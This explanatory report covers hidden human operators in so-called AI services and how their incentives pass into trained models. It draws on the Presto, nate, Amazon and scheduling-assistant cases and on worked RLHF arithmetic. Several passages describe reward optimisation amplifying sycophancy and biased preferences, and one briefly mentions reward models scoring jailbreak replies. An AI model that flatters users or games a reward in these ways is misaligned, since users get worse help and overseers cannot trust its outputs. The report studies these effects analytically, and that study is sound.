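# Hidden human operators in AI services, and whose preferences the systems learn

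## Who the hidden operators are and what they do

Many services that companies sell as artificial intelligence depend in part on paid workers whom the customer does not see. These workers may type in the order that a driver spoke to a machine, correct a reply before it goes out, compare a chatbot's answers or decide which posts a filter should block. In this report, an *operator* is always a worker of this kind, who works between an AI system and its users. (AI developers, including Anthropic, also use the word for a business that deploys their model.) The *user* is the person the service should help, who often does not know that an operator is involved. The *provider* is the company that runs the service, writes the operators' instructions and owns the data. Many providers hire operators through a *contractor firm*, which employs or manages them.

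Providers often record what operators do and train the system on those records so that it can later do the same work alone. A system trained this way picks up preferences, but it is not obvious whose. They could be the user's, if the operator served the user faithfully, or the operator's own, or those of the company that wrote the instructions. They could also come from the operator's *score*, meaning any number on which the operator's pay or job depends, such as points, messages sent, time per task or agreement with an auditor. An operator paid per message has a reason to keep a conversation going whether or not the user benefits, and a model that copies the operator may learn to do the same.

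Services of this kind have two common nicknames. *Pseudo-AI*, which The Guardian used in a headline in 2018, means a product in which people secretly do work that the company credits to software. The writer Astra Taylor coined *fauxtomation* the same year for automation that hides human labour instead of removing it. Both words describe how a service presents itself, and they apply whether or not it trains any system on the hidden work.

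### Four jobs and the records they leave

Some operators answer users under the machine's name. For example, a user asks a virtual assistant for a table for four on Friday, and an operator phones the restaurant, then types the reply that appears as the assistant's. Facebook's assistant M worked partly like this. The provider can store the user's message, whatever else was on the operator's screen, and what the operator wrote or did. These records can be used for *imitation learning*, which means training a model to reproduce what people did in recorded situations. The model predicts a response to each situation, and training adjusts it to make the operator's actual response more probable. After many thousands of examples, the model responds roughly as the operators did. Training doesn't take into account why operators responded as they did, so the model learns a habit they formed to save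 time in the same way as one they formed to be helpful.

Other operators approve or correct what the machine has produced. For example, software drafts an email proposing a call at three o'clock, and an operator notices that the other party lives two time zones away, changes the hour and sends the email. The provider can keep the draft, the operator's verdict and the final text. The final text can serve as an example for the machine to imitate, and the draft and correction together show which version a person preferred. The provider can also count how often operators approve a certain kind of draft unchanged, then let the machine send that kind unchecked. But approvals are hard to interpret, since an operator in a hurry may approve a draft that isn't good.

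A third group rates answers and never talks to the user. A rater sees a question about getting red wine out of a carpet, reads two answers from a chatbot, and marks the better one according to the provider's guidelines. This mark is a *preference label*, a record of which answer a person judged better. With enough labels, a developer can fit a *reward model*, which scores any answer to a question by predicting how much people would like it. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly. Because the reward model also scores answers that no person has read, a few hundred raters can shape the replies that many millions of users get.

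The last job is deciding what a service allows. When someone reports a photograph on a social network, a moderator compares it with the rules and either leaves it up or removes it under a heading such as nudity or violence. The stored photograph and decision can then help train a *classifier*, a model that sorts items into categories, here allowed and forbidden. Once the provider trusts the classifier, it can use it to block similar photographs before any moderator sees them. Moderators are supposed to set aside their own taste. Their decisions reflect how they interpret the provider's rules and what they do to satisfy the people who check their work.

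### The automation rate

Providers commonly measure their dependence on operators by the *automation rate*, the share of tasks a service completes without an operator. If users request N tasks and operators help complete H of them, the rate is 1 − H/N.

A provider that is raising money has every reason to report a high rate. Suppose an operator's work on one order costs a dollar. At a rate of zero, the provider pays a dollar of labour for every order and is in effect a call centre. At 95%, it pays five cents on average, and investors will pay much more for the company because its sales can grow without its payroll growing in proportion. The provider can inflate the rate without inventing data by leaving some workers out of H, restricting N to the easier orders, or quoting its best locations as though they were typical. Outsiders can seldom check, since the provider holds the logs.

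A low automation rate is acceptable in itself, because new systems need examples to learn from. A provider may reasonably start with people doing all the work and automate more of it as examples accumulate. It becomes a problem when the provider tells investors or users that the work is already automated.

### Three cases of hidden work

Three questions about the operators need separate evidence: whether users knew about them, whether their incentives differed from users' interests, and whether their work trained the system. An operator may read users' messages without their knowledge and still want exactly what they want, or may work with their knowledge under a pay rule that rewards acting against their interests. In either case, the work may become training data or may only be used to fill that day's orders. Determining whose preferences a system learned requires evidence about both incentives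 and training, and the best-known cases of concealment do not provide both.

Presto Automation, a Californian restaurant-technology company, sold Presto Voice, which takes spoken orders at drive-thru lanes. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order from January 2025, describes how the product worked. Until September 2022, every unit in service ran on another firm's speech technology. Presto then introduced a version as its own, which transcribed the driver's words and displayed them to an off-site agent, often in the Philippines or India. The agent entered the order, and the system read a confirmation back to the driver. The software could not process any order without an agent. In a more advanced version, which Presto began piloting in June 2023, agents still entered about 70% of orders.

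Meanwhile, Presto was telling investors that its product eliminated human order taking and had a "non-intervention" rate above 95%. The SEC found that this rate counted interventions by restaurant staff but not by the agents abroad. In January 2023, one executive objected that investors were hearing about 95% accuracy while "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto went further that August, according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus*, and said its system took over 95% of orders "without any human intervention". By December, with the SEC investigating, Presto had disclosed that its non-intervention rate averaged 85% across the restaurants using its own technology. When the agents' interventions were counted, the automation rate was zero at most of those restaurants and about 30% at the pilot sites.

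Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine after considering the company's finances. The case was about investors, and the findings do not cover what drivers believed, how Presto paid its agents, or whether it trained anything on their entries. Each entry paired a transcript with the order a person made from it. This is close to ideal material for imitation learning, so it would be a little surprising if nobody had kept the entries, but that is a guess. The work itself seems to involve little conflict of interest, since the agent and the driver presumably both wanted the order to be correct.

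The shopping app nate promised to complete a purchase on any retail website with one tap. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York (2025) announced charges of securities fraud and wire fraud against its founder, Albert Saniger. Prosecutors allege that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre, whom the company called "purchasing assistants", secretly placed the orders by hand while users believed the process was automated. They put the automation rate at effectively zero, and allege that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it and told staff the data was a trade secret. They also allege that in the autumn of 2021 he had engineers build simple bots, of a kind he had earlier disparaged, to handle some of the orders.

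According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025) in the parallel civil suit, an investor asked Saniger in February 2020 how often a human had to get involved. He replied that the automation alone succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, excluding failed cards and sold-out goods and assuming users who represented the entire world. For the company's own target audiences and main retail sites, he claimed more than 99%. At the time, humans processed virtually every order by hand. The SEC also alleges that engineers stood by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases succeeded, and that Saniger gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors whose orders they were to complete promptly. The list is slight evidence about incentives, since it shows the company's interest in its next funding round affecting which orders came first, but it doesn't show how the contractors were paid.

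Saniger raised more than $40 million, and nate closed in January 2023. He has pleaded not guilty, and MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that he was released in December 2025 on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain. The criminal case was still at an early stage in June 2026, with pretrial motions due in September and a status conference on November 5, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's client alert *The First Real Test* (2026). No trial or changed plea had been reported by early December 2026, so the account above remains a set of allegations.

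The most direct statement about training comes from Saniger. According to Quinn Emanuel, after a press report questioned the app in June 2022, he allegedly maintained that nate used people only for payment risk, data labelling, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and purchases in certain "edge cases". Prosecutors dispute the "only", but they accept that he hired data scientists to develop technology he had acquired elsewhere. Some of the contractors' work may well have reached those data scientists. Even if it did, the model they developed never completed purchases consistently, so there is little behaviour in which to look for anyone's preferences.

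Amazon readily agrees that people's work trains its Just Walk Out system, but disputes nearly everything else. The system uses cameras and sensors in a shop to detect what each customer takes from the shelves, and the customer leaves without passing a till. The Information, a technology news site, examined the system's costs in May 2023 in *How Amazon's Big Bet on 'Just Walk Out' Stumbled*. Its reporter Theo Wayt restated the main finding about staff in *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* (2024), writing that as of mid-2022 more than 1,000 people in India had jobs that included labelling images and video for the model and double-checking some transactions. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats a figure from the same reporting that the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against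 a target of 20 to 50.

Few people took notice until April 2024, when Amazon began removing the system from its American grocery stores and a story spread online that workers in India were watching shoppers. Amazon called the reports untrue and wrote that its staff annotate real and synthetic shopping data to improve the models, and do not watch live video to generate receipts. Jon Jenkins, the vice-president in charge, told Axios that the team numbered "way less than 1,000" and helped to verify receipts in a small percentage of cases (*Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out*, 2024). Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, gave the fullest reply in an interview with Fortune (Del Rey, *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*, 2024). He thought 700 "sounds high". He granted that staff had tagged a significant portion of the early transactions in large stores, but said they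 did it afterwards, to find gaps in what the algorithms could handle.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as a "review". The automation rate in mid-2022 was 30% if all 700 reviews came before a receipt went out and no sale had more than one, but it could have been close to 100% if they all came later, to make training labels. The rate was probably somewhere in between, because Kumar also described people checking some sessions before the customer got a receipt. The model assigns a confidence score to each conclusion about who took what, and a person may verify those that fall below a threshold. Staff also annotate sessions that come close to the threshold, to learn what would have raised the model's confidence. Amazon's denial about *live* video is compatible with this, since a worker can check a recording after the shopper has left and before the receipt arrives. As a result, people's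 judgements enter the training data mostly where the model's confidence was lowest.

None of the exchanges cover how Amazon pays or scores these workers, and an accurate receipt would seem to benefit both the shopper and the shop. It is less clear what shoppers knew. Del Rey had reported on people behind the scenes before the first store opened to the public, yet Wayt noted that an Amazon executive was still comparing the technology to "magic" in September 2023. In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close its own Go and Fresh shops, though Just Walk Out was by then running in more than 360 locations belonging to other businesses. Knowing the share of receipts that a person checks would settle most of the argument, but when Del Rey asked for it, Kumar answered that Amazon does not share those numbers.

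## What a model learns from a person paid by a score

The public record on Presto, nate and Amazon doesn't cover both pay and training, so this section uses an invented example. Suppose a human operator writes the replies for a travel company's chat assistant, and a user asks whether she can change her ticket. The operator can look up her fare and tell her what the change would cost, which takes six minutes and has a benefit to her of 10 on some scale. Or he can paste a stock reply with a link to the company's page on ticket changes, which takes one minute and has a benefit of 3. The company pays ten cents for each reply it accepts, and its checks are loose enough that both kinds pass.

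Careful replies earn him about $1 an hour, while stock replies earn him $6. If he sends the stock reply 90% of the time, the average user gets 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.7, instead of the 10 she would get if every reply were careful.

When the queue is long, stock replies may serve the users as a group better. In an hour he can write ten careful replies, worth 100 altogether, or sixty stock replies, worth 180. But a language model with access to the fares can write either kind in seconds. If it copies him, it adopts a compromise that made sense only because his time was short.

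### Why better pay is hard to design

Doubling the rate would double both wages, so stock replies would still earn six times as much per hour as careful ones. The company could check replies more strictly, but an operator loses only a minute on a rejected stock reply. Even if the company accepted every careful reply, stock replies would pay better until it rejected five out of every six of them. It could instead offer more than sixty cents for a careful reply, but then it would need someone who can tell a careful reply from one that is merely long.

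*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what an employer should do when it can measure only part of a job. One example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of whatever the tests covered. A bonus makes people work harder and also affects how they divide their attention between duties.

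Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known result comes from a model in which a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The burden on the worker depends only on total effort, and the worker will do a certain amount without a bonus. The job is worthless if the unmeasured task gets no effort. They prove that, among pay rules consisting of a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to measured output, the best one sets the bonus to zero. A worker on a flat wage doesn't mind how the effort is divided and will follow the employer's instructions. Even a tiny bonus makes effort on the measured task more rewarding, so the worker puts all of it there. This result holds even for workers who don't mind risky pay, whereas the usual argument for flat wages is that workers dislike it.

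The travel company doesn't meet all of these conditions. A stock reply is still worth 3, so careless work has some value and some payment per reply might be best. Few people would answer ticket questions all day without an incentive, and a flat wage might lead to slow work. Doing one task can also make the other easier, since an operator who has studied the fare rules for one user can answer the next one faster. The more general finding still applies. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonus should be on any task that competes with it for attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers rarely use piece rates and often monitor quality closely when they do. They also suggest dividing the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks for strong bonuses and another does the rest.

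Paying operators for accuracy gives them less reason to check a machine's drafts when most are already right. If 97% of the drafts are right, an operator who approves everything unread is right 97% of the time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) makes this point about data labelling, where an accuracy bonus rewards effort less as the AI becomes more reliable.

### Copying the operator

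Imitation learning on this operator's record means estimating one number, the probability q that the model sends the stock reply. If he sent it k times out of n, the model would produce that record with probability proportional to q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k). This is highest at q = k/n, which is 0.9 here, so the model learns to send the stock reply 90% of the time.

More data won't help the user, because it only improves the estimate of the operator's habit. That estimate will typically be off by about 3 percentage points with 100 recorded replies and by about 0.3 with 10,000. The benefit to users settles at 3.7. It falls to 3 if the company sets the model to always give its most probable reply, which is always the stock one.

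### From choices to rewards

The company could instead fit a reward model and train the assistant against it. This two-stage method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Suppose the company counts each of the operator's choices as a comparison, won by the reply he sent. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that each reply has a reward r and that people choose A over B with probability

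P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, which approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Only the difference matters, so d stands for the stock reply's lead. Fitting the formula to the record means solving 0.9 = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), which gives exp(−d) = 1/9 and d = ln 9, or about 2.2. The reward model now rates the stock reply 2.2 above the careful one, although the stock reply is worth 7 less to the user.

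In the second stage, the assistant trains to earn as much reward as it can, minus a penalty for departing from the model it started as. Let p be the share of stock replies and β the size of the penalty, and suppose that the starting model is even-handed and sends each reply half the time. Training then maximises

p × d − β × [p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))],

where the square brackets hold the standard measure of departure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = d/β. With a penalty of 0.5, the right-hand side is 2 × ln 9, so the odds on the stock reply are 9 squared, or 81 to 1. The assistant sends it 98.8% of the time, and the average user's benefit drops to about 3.1.

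The tilt grows because the reward model turns how often the operator chose each reply into an amount of reward. The operator's nine-to-one habit became a lead of 2.2, so without a penalty, an assistant that maximises reward never sends the lower-scoring, careful reply. The penalty keeps that reply in use. At β = 1 the odds against it are 9 to 1, the same as the operator's, and at β = 2 they fall to 3 to 1.

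*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case *preference collapse*. In its example, 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other, and training without a penalty produces a model that gives only the first. The paper also shows that the even-handed start is a simplifying assumption. In tests with two small language models, the starting model often gave nearly all of the probability to one response in a sampled pair. The starting odds multiply the result, so if the travel company first trained its assistant by imitation, at 9 to 1, and then applied the same reward and penalty, the assistant would end at 729 to 1. The paper also notes that real reward models are imperfect, and that a penalty other than 1 may partly correct the scale of their scores, which would make the distortion smaller than the formula implies.

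Repeated training compounds the effect. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes a derivation for the case where developers train in rounds and measure the penalty each time from the latest model. In theory, k such rounds on the same reward are equivalent to one round with the penalty divided by k. Two rounds with a penalty of 0.5 would take the travel assistant from even odds to 6,561 to 1.

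Experiments on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, support the direction of the drift, though the bias in the reward there has nothing to do with pay. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, added a user's wrong guess to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the guess and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidate answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where endorsing answers had scored higher on average and fell on the others.

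Their proof shows that training makes a behaviour of any kind more common exactly when that behaviour correlates with higher reward (strictly, with an exponential function of the reward) among the starting model's own replies. Optimisation amplifies a bias already in the reward, which comes from the people who supplied the labels. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, neither of which a developer has, so it predicts the direction of change better than the amount.

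### Noise and bias

Raters' random mistakes average out in a large dataset, which is a natural defence of this method. Suppose the travel company asks raters to compare the careful reply with the stock one, and 30% of them answer at random without reading. The rest choose the careful reply, which is better, 90% of the time. The careful reply still wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78% of comparisons. The reward model ranks it first, though by less than it should, and training at a penalty of 0.5 raises its share from 50% to about 93%. Random answers can narrow the careful reply's lead, but they can't reverse it while any careful raters remain.

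Now suppose that the other 30% of raters have a reason to prefer the worse reply and choose it 90% of the time. The better reply then wins 66% of the time. If such raters make up a fraction s of the pool, it wins 0.9 − 0.8s, which reaches 50% when they are half the pool. When they are 60% of the pool, the better reply wins 42% of the time, and the same training that corrected the noise lowers its share further, to about 34%.

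*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that preference learning still ranks replies correctly, apart from some odd cases, if the errors in how people value each reply are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply. Paying raters by the comparison breaks this condition, because none of them has a reason to open the fare rules and all of them will tend to overrate a confident wrong answer. Hiring more raters on the same terms would reduce the random errors but not this shared one.

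### Taste, pay and the user's interest

A 90% rate of stock replies could have several causes. The operator may like short answers, he may be responding to the pay, or he may judge that most users only want the link. Suppose, in the spirit of the Bradley-Terry formula, that the logarithm of the odds on his sending the stock reply is

t + 8.3k − 7c.

Here t is his personal taste for stock replies, k is how strongly he responds to each extra cent per minute (stock replies pay 8.3 cents more), and c is how much weight he gives to the user's benefit (careful replies are worth 7 more). The company can't determine these three values, however many replies it stores, because the record gives only the total, 2.2, and therefore only one equation.

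The table lists three operators who fit the record equally well, and what each would do if the company switched to a flat wage, so that pay no longer affected the choice.

| What moves the operator | Stock replies at ten cents each | Stock replies on a flat wage |
|---|---|---|
| Taste alone (t = 2.2) | 90% | 90% |
| Pay alone (k = 0.26) | 90% | 50% |
| Concern for the user, outweighed by pay (k = 0.5, c = 0.28) | 90% | 12% |

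The company can therefore learn k by changing the pay rule. It would have to assign operators to the two rules at random, since a flat wage may attract different people. It still couldn't tell whether the third operator looks up fares out of concern for users or simply enjoys it. To find out, it needs to measure what happens to users, such as whether each one managed to change her ticket or had to write again. It could then find the questions for which the link works just as well. An operator who cares about users would save time on those questions, while one who enjoys looking up fares would do it anyway.

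The difficulty is more general than this example. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a set of goals plus a *planner*, which turns goals into actions, mistakes included. Even if an observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, any set of goals would fit that behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. The travel operator could have a perfect planner and the sole goal of sending the replies he sends, or a perfectly bad planner and the opposite goal. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because these strange pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of human goals and errors is more complicated.

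They conclude that the observer needs assumptions from outside the record. Some of these are easy to supply. An operator would almost certainly rather earn $6 an hour than $1, and the company knows its own pay rule. But the standard Bradley-Terry fit does not use that knowledge. It assumes that people choose the better reply with some random error, an assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann note can fail when the errors are systematic.

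### Raters who differ

Real datasets combine the work of many people, often working on different terms. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a person's judgement but isn't among the reward model's inputs. The rater's identity is one example, and the pay rule fits the definition too. Suppose 70% of the travel company's choices come from operators on piece rates, who send the stock reply 90% of the time, and 30% from operators on a flat wage, who send it 10% of the time. Stock replies win 66% of the combined choices, so the reward model ranks them first. If those proportions were reversed, careful replies would rank first. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes feedback as "elicited through a mechanism, not passively observed". The mechanism includes whom the contractor firm hires and how it pays them, and economists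 have designed payments meant to make honest rating worthwhile.

With only two replies, the one that wins more often gets the higher reward, but with three or more, the ranking depends on a voting rule. Some systems use an openly chosen rule, as the research assistant Evorus did for its workers' votes. In RLHF, the rule follows from the mathematics of the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks replies by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a reply beats the others. At the best fit, each reply's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Because the predicted rate rises with the reply's reward, the rewards follow the same order as the actual win rates. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

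*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a small example of how this can go wrong. Two people out of five rank red above green and green above blue. The other three rank blue above red and red above green. If the colors are scored by how many individual comparisons they win, red comes first with seven, ahead of blue with six and green with two, although three of the five people like blue best. Without green, which all five rank below red, blue would have beaten red by three to two.

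This matters for language models because the set of replies being compared depends partly on chance. A model may produce twenty versions of one stock reply and only one careful reply. Halpern and colleagues explain that such near-copies can change the rewards of the other replies, so the ranking depends on how often the model produced each kind. They also say the Borda count favours broad acceptability over strong support, and report the classic complaint that it rewards bland answers. A stock reply that no rater strongly dislikes could do well under such a rule even if every rater were honest.

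The Borda count also doesn't reflect how much anyone gains. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with two options, the first worth 0 to everybody. If the second is worth 3 to half of the people and −1 to the rest, its average value is 1. If it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, its average is −1. Votes split evenly in both cases, so no method that uses only comparisons can determine which option is better on average. In the travel example, the record doesn't include the values 10 and 3. If the careful reply were worth 1,000 to the user and the operator made the same choices, the labels would be the same.

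The theorem needs unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the replies, and a reward model free to give each reply any score. Actual reward models are neural networks that have to generalise from a few comparisons per question, so the Borda count only approximates what they do. Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces the *Copeland rule*, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head majorities they win. Blue would then come first in the colour example. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. But *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that RLHF can violate them even when every pair gets the same number of comparisons. So a provider may change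 whose view prevails through a data-processing step it considers routine.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested how hidden context affects a real reward model. They took a public dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and had GPT-3.5 relabel half of it by the opposite standard, so that the question no longer indicated which standard applied. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of replies to *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. A model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful reply higher in under 4% of pairs, compared with 25% for a model trained on the mixture.

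Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of one. Its predictions revealed the mixture even though the model was given no information about it. In one version, the share of variation that the replies explained was 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone, but 0.53 for the two together. However, the method works by finding disagreement, and a pay rule that covers everyone may produce very little. If all the travel company's operators earn ten cents a reply, they will mostly agree on the stock reply, and the data will look cleaner than if some of them were on a flat wage.

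## Scheduling and concierge assistants, 2014 to 2018

In 2014 a New York start-up called x.ai (unrelated to Elon Musk's xAI) introduced Amy Ingram, an assistant that arranged meetings by email. Clara offered a similar service, while GoButler, Magic and Facebook's M promised to handle almost any errand a customer requested by message. University researchers had already built Chorus, in which paid workers jointly held a conversation as a single assistant. The start-ups wanted software to take over eventually, but until it could, human operators did much of the work under the assistant's name.

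Ellen Huet of Bloomberg interviewed several of these operators in April 2016, for an article that Mortgage Professional America reprinted. By her count, investors had put at least $50 million into such companies in two years. Her interviews are good evidence about working conditions but weaker evidence about what the software learned, which most of the companies did not disclose.

### Amy's trainers

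To schedule a meeting, a user copied Amy into an email. x.ai's software scanned the message and guessed what its phrases meant, such as that "tomorrow" meant Tuesday. An operator, whom x.ai called an AI trainer, then checked the guess by clicking on and highlighting phrases. The software wrote a reply based on the checked guess and sent it under Amy's name. Former trainers told Huet that a few months earlier they were still looking over parts of almost every incoming email. A spokeswoman said trainers still verified "the vast majority" of the information so that the system could improve.

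Users had little reason to suspect that humans were involved. The reviewer in MIT Technology Review's *Is now a good time to meet your new virtual assistant* (2015) tried many conversational styles on Amy, found that none confused her, and credited the software. CBS News' *Let an AI personal assistant schedule your day* described Amy as a bot, "not a human being". A trainer who worked on Amy in 2016 and 2017 later told HireArt, the staffing firm that had supplied x.ai with contractors, that people emailed Amy things they did not think a human would ever read.

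Willie Calvin joined x.ai as a trainer in December 2014, a few months after graduating from the University of Chicago, on a salary of $45,000. He expected to spend half his time developing the product, but that work never materialized. Instead, he sometimes sat at a computer for 12 hours a day, highlighting phrases. On some days in early 2015, he said, trainers worked from 7 a.m. until 9:30 p.m. because they could not leave until they had emptied the email queue. He quit the following October.

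x.ai would not discuss its trainers' schedules. Kristal Bergfield, who managed them, said the company "would never tell people that they need to work those hours", and that the job had changed over time. The trainer whom HireArt interviewed remembered it more fondly but described the same highlighting, and shifts that covered the whole day and night. By then x.ai seems to have staffed the night properly instead of keeping the day's trainers late.

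Calvin's salary works out at about $22 an hour for a 40-hour week and $14 for a 60-hour one. It did not depend on how many emails he checked, so it was a flat wage in Holmstrom and Milgrom's sense, but the rule about the queue still gave him a reason to rush. A trainer who confirmed the software's guesses without reading them would get home earlier, and the software would then have been trained on its own mistakes, which a person had marked as correct.

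There are reasons to doubt that this did much damage. The trainers mostly marked times and dates, which usually have a right answer, and users would notice if a careless mark put a meeting on the wrong day. Former trainers also said that they wanted to protect Amy from bad data and that the service noticeably improved. The long days are well attested, but their effect on the model is a guess. Someone with x.ai's logs could settle the question by comparing the error rates at nine in the morning and nine at night.

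### GoButler's queue

GoButler, also in New York, took requests by text message and said on its website that it fulfilled them with "human-assisted AI". Lucy Pichardo, who answered requests, saw each one appear in Zendesk, a customer-service program, and placed the order herself through a delivery service such as Postmates or Seamless. Customers constantly asked her whether she was a robot. She and another former employee, Alex Gioiella, told Huet that the only automation they saw was an occasional marketing message.

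The company called these workers Heroes. They worked from eight to four or from four to midnight, and for one week a month from midnight to eight, taking over shared desks from the previous shift. They had to eat lunch at those desks. In December 2015 they attended the office holiday party in half-hour turns to keep enough people at their computers. A spokeswoman said the company's leaders took turns at the desks too.

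A Hero usually handled up to five requests at once, and up to ten at busy times. A worker with five open requests could give each one twelve minutes of attention an hour, and a worker with ten could give each one six. Gioiella, who supervised the Heroes, said she tried to stall certain orders to give her staff time to get through the rest.

This is direct testimony that workload changed what users got. When she stalled an order, the customer waited longer because of staffing rather than anything about the order, and GoButler presumably did not mention this. Stalling may still have been the right decision for customers as a group, since the alternative was probably to do every order badly. In a log, though, a stalled order would look like one that takes a long time to fulfil, and a model that imitated the log could learn to put off orders of that kind.

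GoButler probably never trained such a model. In February 2016 it dismissed all 25 Heroes and announced that it would become fully automated, beginning with flight bookings. One former Hero told Huet that most requests had been for pizza or Chipotle, and records of those requests would have been little help in selling plane tickets. Gioiella thought that GoButler could no longer afford its staff. The company denied being in financial trouble, but said that its margins were much better without so many employees. It is not known what GoButler did with the Heroes' conversations.

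### Splitting the work into small steps

Microsoft's researchers were meanwhile building a scheduling assistant called Cal, and published far more about how it worked than the start-ups did about theirs. *Calendar.help* (Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues, 2017) describes how the project began in April 2015 with no scheduling software. Six freelance assistants shared an email inbox and arranged 146 meetings for 11 busy people. The researchers studied the assistants' work, then divided the common cases into small steps, such as finding the length of a meeting or deciding whether an email concerned a new meeting or an existing one.

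In the resulting design, software attempts each step first. If its confidence is low, or if nobody has automated that step, an operator sees the relevant part of the email with a few options beside it. An operator who cannot answer presses a button to send the whole request to an operator with scheduling expertise, who can read all the messages and decide what to do next. In the largest trial, from April to August 2016, 178 employees of a large technology company asked Cal for 1,894 meetings, and Cal scheduled 1,626 of them. Most of the rest were tests or recruiters' approaches to people who may not have wanted a new job.

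Cranshaw and colleagues report that 39% of requests never reached the expert stage. Operators still carried out most of the small steps by hand, so this figure is not an automation rate. The other 61% needed an expert, often for ordinary reasons: invitees sent several replies or unexpected ones, could not make any of the proposed times, or did not answer.

Cal's operators worked in shifts. The researchers chose an hourly wage over the per-task payment usual for small online tasks, and in the last two trials a staffing company paid well above the legal minimum, with benefits. The design also left operators little room to follow their own tastes or serve their own interests, because they answered factual questions, such as whether an email concerned a new meeting.

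The researchers then tested whether software could learn one of these steps from the operators' answers. Cal had emailed invitees a list of possible times, and operators had read each reply and ticked the times the invitee accepted. A simple classifier learned to do the same from words such as "Monday", "first" and "all". It made the right decision on 88% of individual times, compared with 64% for a program that always gave the most common answer. It got every time on the list right in 73% of replies, compared with 11% for the other program.

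The classifier fairly clearly learned from the invitees' choices, with little influence from the operators' own preferences. An operator ticked Wednesday at nine, for example, because the invitee had agreed to that time. This is the best outcome that any of these assistants achieved in public, but it is modest, because the classifier handled only one small step of the job, and the researchers built it after the trial and had not yet put it into service.

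The operators' work also changed Cal without any machine learning. In early trials, experts kept emailing invitees to ask for their phone numbers because some users wanted the number in the invitation. The researchers noticed and added a standard step that asked for it. When a habit enters a system this way, a designer has to approve it and can ask why people do it, a check that imitation learning lacks.

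The designers had preferences too, and they decided how often Cal would chase people who did not reply. One invitee, a job candidate, complained to the recruiter that Cal was too pushy. Because the first automatic reminder had brought in an estimated 15% to 22% more replies, the researchers then built a second, which they expected to add 5% to 7% without an operator's help. The extra reminder saves the provider labour and serves the person who wants the meeting, but it also means another email for invitees like the candidate, who never signed up for Cal.

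Operators sometimes helped users in ways that weren't part of any assigned step. While arranging a routine meeting, one operator told a user that her email signature contained a typo. An operator who saw only the sentence about Wednesday would miss the typo, and a model trained on ticked times could not learn to detect such errors. Cranshaw and colleagues cite the typo as a reason to doubt that complete automation is desirable even for easy tasks, and suggest that some users might pay extra to keep people involved.

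### Nine dollars or $199

Clara charged $199 a month for each user and employed contractors who reviewed some of the emails. Its chief executive, Maran Nelson, told Huet that she would rather sell an expensive service that used people, if reliable scheduling required them. She would not say how many contractors Clara had or what share of emails they read. She complained that the whole industry was opaque, and recalled her frustration when Clara was three months old and many investors congratulated it on having a fully automated bot.

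x.ai planned to charge about $9. Its founder, Dennis Mortensen, wrote that American office workers schedule ten billion formal meetings a year and that only a machine could take them all on.

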